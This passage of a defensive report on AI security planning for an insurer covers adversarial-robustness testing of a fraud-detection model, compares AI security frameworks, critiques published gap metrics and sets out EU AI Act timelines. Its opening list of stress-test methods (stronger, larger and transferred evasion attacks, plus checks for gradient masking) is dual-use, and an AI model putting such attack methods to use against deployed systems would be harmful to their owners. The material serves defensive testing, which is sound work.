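- Attacks the new model with many more steps than the developers used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against seven steps, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when they attacked with 20.
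- Increases the size of the permitted changes until accuracy collapses. An attacker who can move every colour value by more than half its range can turn any photo plain grey, so a model that still scores well has a faulty test, not a good defence.
- Makes altered photos on a different model and tries them on this one. If they work better than an attack with full access, the developers should suspect gradient masking.
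- Spends a week designing an attack for this particular defence, with the code and the parameters to hand.

Finally, the tester submits 20 staged photos with changes that the training didn't cover, such as retouched paint, stickers and other people's cars. If the model stops fewer than six, the insurer's 30% estimate was too high for these attacks, and the insurer should redo the break-even calculation before putting the model into service.

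## What the security frameworks leave out

The insurer based its order of work on threat models and on estimates of loss and effort. A typical security framework is a long list of controls, with little help in deciding which to do first, estimating how much work each takes or telling when it is finished. The textbook roadmap and NIST's Cyber AI Profile at least suggest priorities, but most of the seven other frameworks below don't.

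### Seven frameworks and their status

- **2023 guidelines.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the work on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023. They are voluntary.
- **UK code and EN 304 223.** The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* dates from January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 trackable items, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. The specification then became a European standard, EN 304 223, or ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).
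- **ISO/IEC 27090.** This international standard came out in October 2026, after four years of work. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to it, counts at least a dozen attacks with about a page of advice on each.
- **Secure AI Framework (SAIF).** Google introduced it in 2023 and extended it to AI agents in October 2025.
- **OWASP AI Exchange.** Volunteers keep this free online guide up to date. It has no fixed editions, so a team that relies on it should save a dated copy.
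- **NIST's control overlays.** An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. The project, now called COSIS, has five planned use cases, from assistants to groups of agents. NIST intended to release the first full drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In late October, NIST still offered only January's outline for predictive AI.
- **CIS guides.** In April 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit organisation, released three guides with the security companies Astrix and Cequence. As Knowles (2026), in *CIS launches AI security guides for models & agents*, reports, they cover language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data.

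Some of these frameworks share content. EN 304 223 builds on both the 2023 guidelines and the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, so a control that appears in all three has closer to one independent recommendation than three.

In the table, the entries for ISO/IEC 27090 and the CIS guides follow the descriptions by ISO27001security and Knowles.

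| Framework | Intended reader | Order given | Exit tests | Cost or effort | Likelihood evidence | Training data | Purchased models | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Organisations that build AI systems, including on other people's models | Four life-cycle stages | None | None | None | Document and protect it | Check the supplier | An option to consider |
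| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Five life-cycle phases | Trackable items without pass marks | None | None | Document its sources | Justify using poorly documented ones | Resistance to attack required, method left open |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Organisations that develop or use AI | By attack | None described | None described | None described | Has advice on poisoning | Has advice on model poisoning | Has advice on evasion |
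| SAIF | Organisations that build or use AI | Six elements, not a schedule | A questionnaire without pass marks | None | None | Controls on its quality and integrity | Separate duties for makers and users of models | A listed control |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Security staff and developers | General steps, then controls by attack | Advice on testing, no pass marks | None | Advice on estimating it | Several controls against poisoning | Supply-chain controls | A listed control |
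| NIST overlays | Organisations with NIST's moderate controls in place | Catalogue order | Quality limits that the organisation sets | None | None | Provenance and integrity checks proposed | Same threat modelling as for in-house models | Not named |
| CIS guides | Companies that use language models and agents | Prioritised recommendations | None described | None described | None described | Not a reported topic | Access, credentials and connections | Not a reported topic |

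The emptiest columns are cost and likelihood, which the insurer needed most for its ranking.

The order in which a framework lists its controls often doesn't reflect their priority. NIST's catalogue is alphabetical by code, so access control (AC) comes first and provenance (SR) is second to last in the outline. A team following this order would secure its physical power supply long before recording where its training data came from.

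The CIS guides come closest to setting priorities. They extend the general CIS Controls, which include a starter group of measures for organisations with few security staff. However, the guides give prominence to credentials and software interfaces, which Astrix and Cequence sell products to protect. The guides would help the insurer most with System C and very little with poisoned claims in System A.

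### Counting the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure gaps, but it covers none of these seven. It audits three documents that organisations sometimes use as security guides: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge that the last two were not designed as security standards.

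Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded every provision that could weaken security if followed as written. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and each concern needed support from at least three of the experts.

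The audit identified 136 concerns. The researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The headline figures are much less reliable. The NIST framework supposedly leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but the formula counts a concern as "unaddressed" if the researchers rated it high or extremely high, regardless of whether the framework addresses it. The figure also doesn't match the paper's table, which gives NIST 17 such concerns out of 28, or 60.7%. Elsewhere the paper assigns those 28 concerns to ALTAI, but swapping the two rows would give NIST 62.8%, which doesn't match either. For the ICO toolkit, the paper reports 80%, while the table gives 19 out of 30, or 63.3%.

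Another measure, the Attack Vector Potential Index, is meant to show how exposed a framework leaves its users. The researchers sorted the concerns into four root causes, such as vague wording. For each cause, the index multiplies its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and then adds up the results. A document with a single mild concern would therefore score 1, the maximum. A document with 100 grave concerns, spread evenly over the four causes, would score only:

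4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25

The index measures how much the concerns cluster in one cause. ALTAI scored highest, at 0.51, but this doesn't make it the riskiest document to rely on.

The paper also reports average root-cause scores of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two. Each document's scores add up to 1, so the average depends only on the number of causes and is always 0.33 for three causes and 0.25 for four.

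The list of vague and optional provisions is still useful to anyone who relies on these documents, but it can't show which attacks the documents leave out, because the researchers looked for faults in the existing provisions. Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that they made no allowance for concerns they missed.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) does compare the coverage of MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists, industry guidelines and Cisco's own framework, rating each on seven aspects. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, while the others get 3 out of a possible 28 between them. Cisco sells security products and chose the aspects itself, and several of them match its framework's design principles. ATLAS, for example, gets a "No" for content safety, though it catalogues attacks, not offensive outputs.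 None of the aspects covers effort, order of work or exit tests.

Academic papers can have the same bias. Huang and colleagues rate their own method as the only one that depends little on the assessor, although a person still has to inspect the evidence and score each control. *CORTEX* (2025) says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no formal method for measuring risk, then proposes a score of its own. The criticism may be fair, but it is worth checking against the framework.

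### Does "not mentioned" mean "not covered"?

Searching a framework for a word is a poor way to find a gap. It is better to find the nearest broader requirement, imagine following it literally, and see whether the specific work would get done. This gives different answers for five items:

| Item | Where it seems to be missing | What a closer look shows |
|---|---|---|
| A second factor for logins | NIST's overlay outline | Covered by the moderate controls that NIST assumes are in place |
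| Code injection (getting a system to run an attacker's commands) | NIST's attack taxonomy | Partly covered by the overlay outline, which recommends checking incoming data for system commands |
| Adversarial training | NIST's overlay outline | The outline suggests measuring resistance to known attacks and leaves the method open |
| Dishonest employees | ISO/IEC 27090 | Its advice on poisoning should help, but may not lead to a second label on each test claim |
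| A year of old weekly models | NIST's overlay outline | A real gap, because recent backups could meet the general backup requirement and all contain a poisoned model |

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) is the source of the second item and lists code injection among the attacks that the taxonomy doesn't cover. That is a fair description of the taxonomy, but not of NIST's guidance as a whole. The criticism about employees comes from ISO27001security, which says that the standard largely disregards threats from inside an organisation.

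Incident response is also missing from the outline's proposed controls because it is one of the controls assumed to be in place already. The insurer has never put all of those assumed controls in place, so the omission is a gap for the insurer.

### Why the authors leave out the order

A reasonable defence of the frameworks is that no single order would suit every organisation. A delivery company whose vehicles must recognise pedestrians may need adversarial training early, and a company that only buys hosted assistants can't do it at all. The frameworks therefore describe outcomes and leave the order to each organisation's risk assessment. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the expectations in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as "intentionally outcome-oriented", so that organisations can fit the controls and evidence to their own sector. NIST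 likewise expects organisations to tailor its overlay and apply it as needed.

This works well for a bank with a risk department, but a small team has to do the hardest part alone and may not know enough about attacks on models to do it well. The insurer needed an investigator, a developer and several weeks before it could rank anything.

A framework could help such a team without imposing an order by stating which controls depend on others, giving a range for the effort, and describing one test for each control. A signature check, for example, needs protected keys whether the team works in a hospital or an insurance company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that effective standards turn complex requirements into measurable specifications that organisations can adopt.

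### What one attempt to fill the gaps adds

CSET has tried to make the existing guidance more practical. Its researchers first condensed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, April 2026) turned these into 232 steps by splitting each recommendation into actions and the things they apply to, then grouping similar pairs. The steps cover safety and governance as well as security.

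For each step, the guide states what to do, when to do it in the adoption of a system, at which level of the organisation, which team should help, how to do it and why. The "how" is short advice and references drawn from a collection of over 1,200 resources. The "why" is a link to the recommendations behind the step.

The stages are in a sensible order. Teams map assets and data flows, then assess risks, and only then build or buy the system. Before deployment, they plan their response to incidents and test whether they can restore systems, much earlier than in the textbook roadmap.

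The insurer still couldn't follow the guide as it stands. Divided equally, 60 person-weeks would leave about 1.3 working days for each of the 232 steps. The guide names 19 kinds of team, from finance to physical security, while the insurer has little more than one full-time person for this work. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that their guide still has the one-size-fits-all problem and recommend using it as a baseline.

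For example, the guide places its data provenance step in planning, at the data level. The insurer would have to add that the engineer owns the work, that it takes a week (an invented figure, like the insurer's others), and that it depends on the inventory. The step also needs an exit test, such as finding out within an hour who last changed the label on a randomly chosen claim.

### What EU law requires, and when

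Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must have protections against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become future inputs.

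The article doesn't prescribe adversarial training or any other particular defence, and it doesn't set an order for defences or a threshold for passing. EN 304 223 may help an organisation meet the article's requirements, but following the standard doesn't prove compliance. The standard's page at EVS, the Estonian standards body (*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation.

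High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

If the insurer operated in the EU, its three systems would probably not be high-risk. The law's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but not checking motor claims for fraud. If the insurer also had a small model that priced health policies, the deadline would give managers a strong reason to move the engineer to that model, even if System A was losing far more money to fraud.

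Deadlines can also move while the threats stay the same. A company that had tied its logging project to the original date might have postponed it by 16 months, and it could not recreate the missing logs later. A fixed date may also encourage a team to finish the documents an inspector will read before it finishes the controls those documents describe.

Dates do help a security team get money and attention. The insurer should treat each date as a deadline for the required work and count a possible fine as part of the loss in its risk ranking. As long as it meets the deadlines, it can keep the order that saves the most.

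### Using two frameworks together

Two frameworks are enough for a small team if one is organised by control and the other by attack. The insurer could use EN 304 223, which is free to download, with the OWASP AI Exchange. The UK code would add little because it mostly overlaps with the standard.

1. **Make one list.** Copy the standard's requirements into a spreadsheet, one to a row. At ten minutes each, 72 items would take 12 hours. Mark those that the baseline controls already meet.
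2. **Compare it with the threat models.** For each attack path, find the rows that would stop or reveal the attack. If there are none, look in the OWASP guide.
3. **Test the apparent gaps.** Check broader requirements and any controls the framework takes for granted. If following them literally wouldn't get the work done, add a row.
4. **Use local knowledge.** General frameworks are unlikely to suggest investigating a random 1% of claims, which is the insurer's first control against the fraud ring. That idea has to come from people who understand the business.
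5. **Fill in the missing columns.** Give each row an owner, an effort estimate, the work it depends on and an exit test. Add a range for the likelihood of the attack, with the reason for it.
6. **Rank the rows.** Use the saving per week of work, put dependencies first and check the result against legal dates. Record the reason for every requirement the team postpones or rejects.

A colleague then picks three attack paths at random and traces each to a row in the spreadsheet. If a row has no owner or no exit test, the team has copied a requirement without planning the work.
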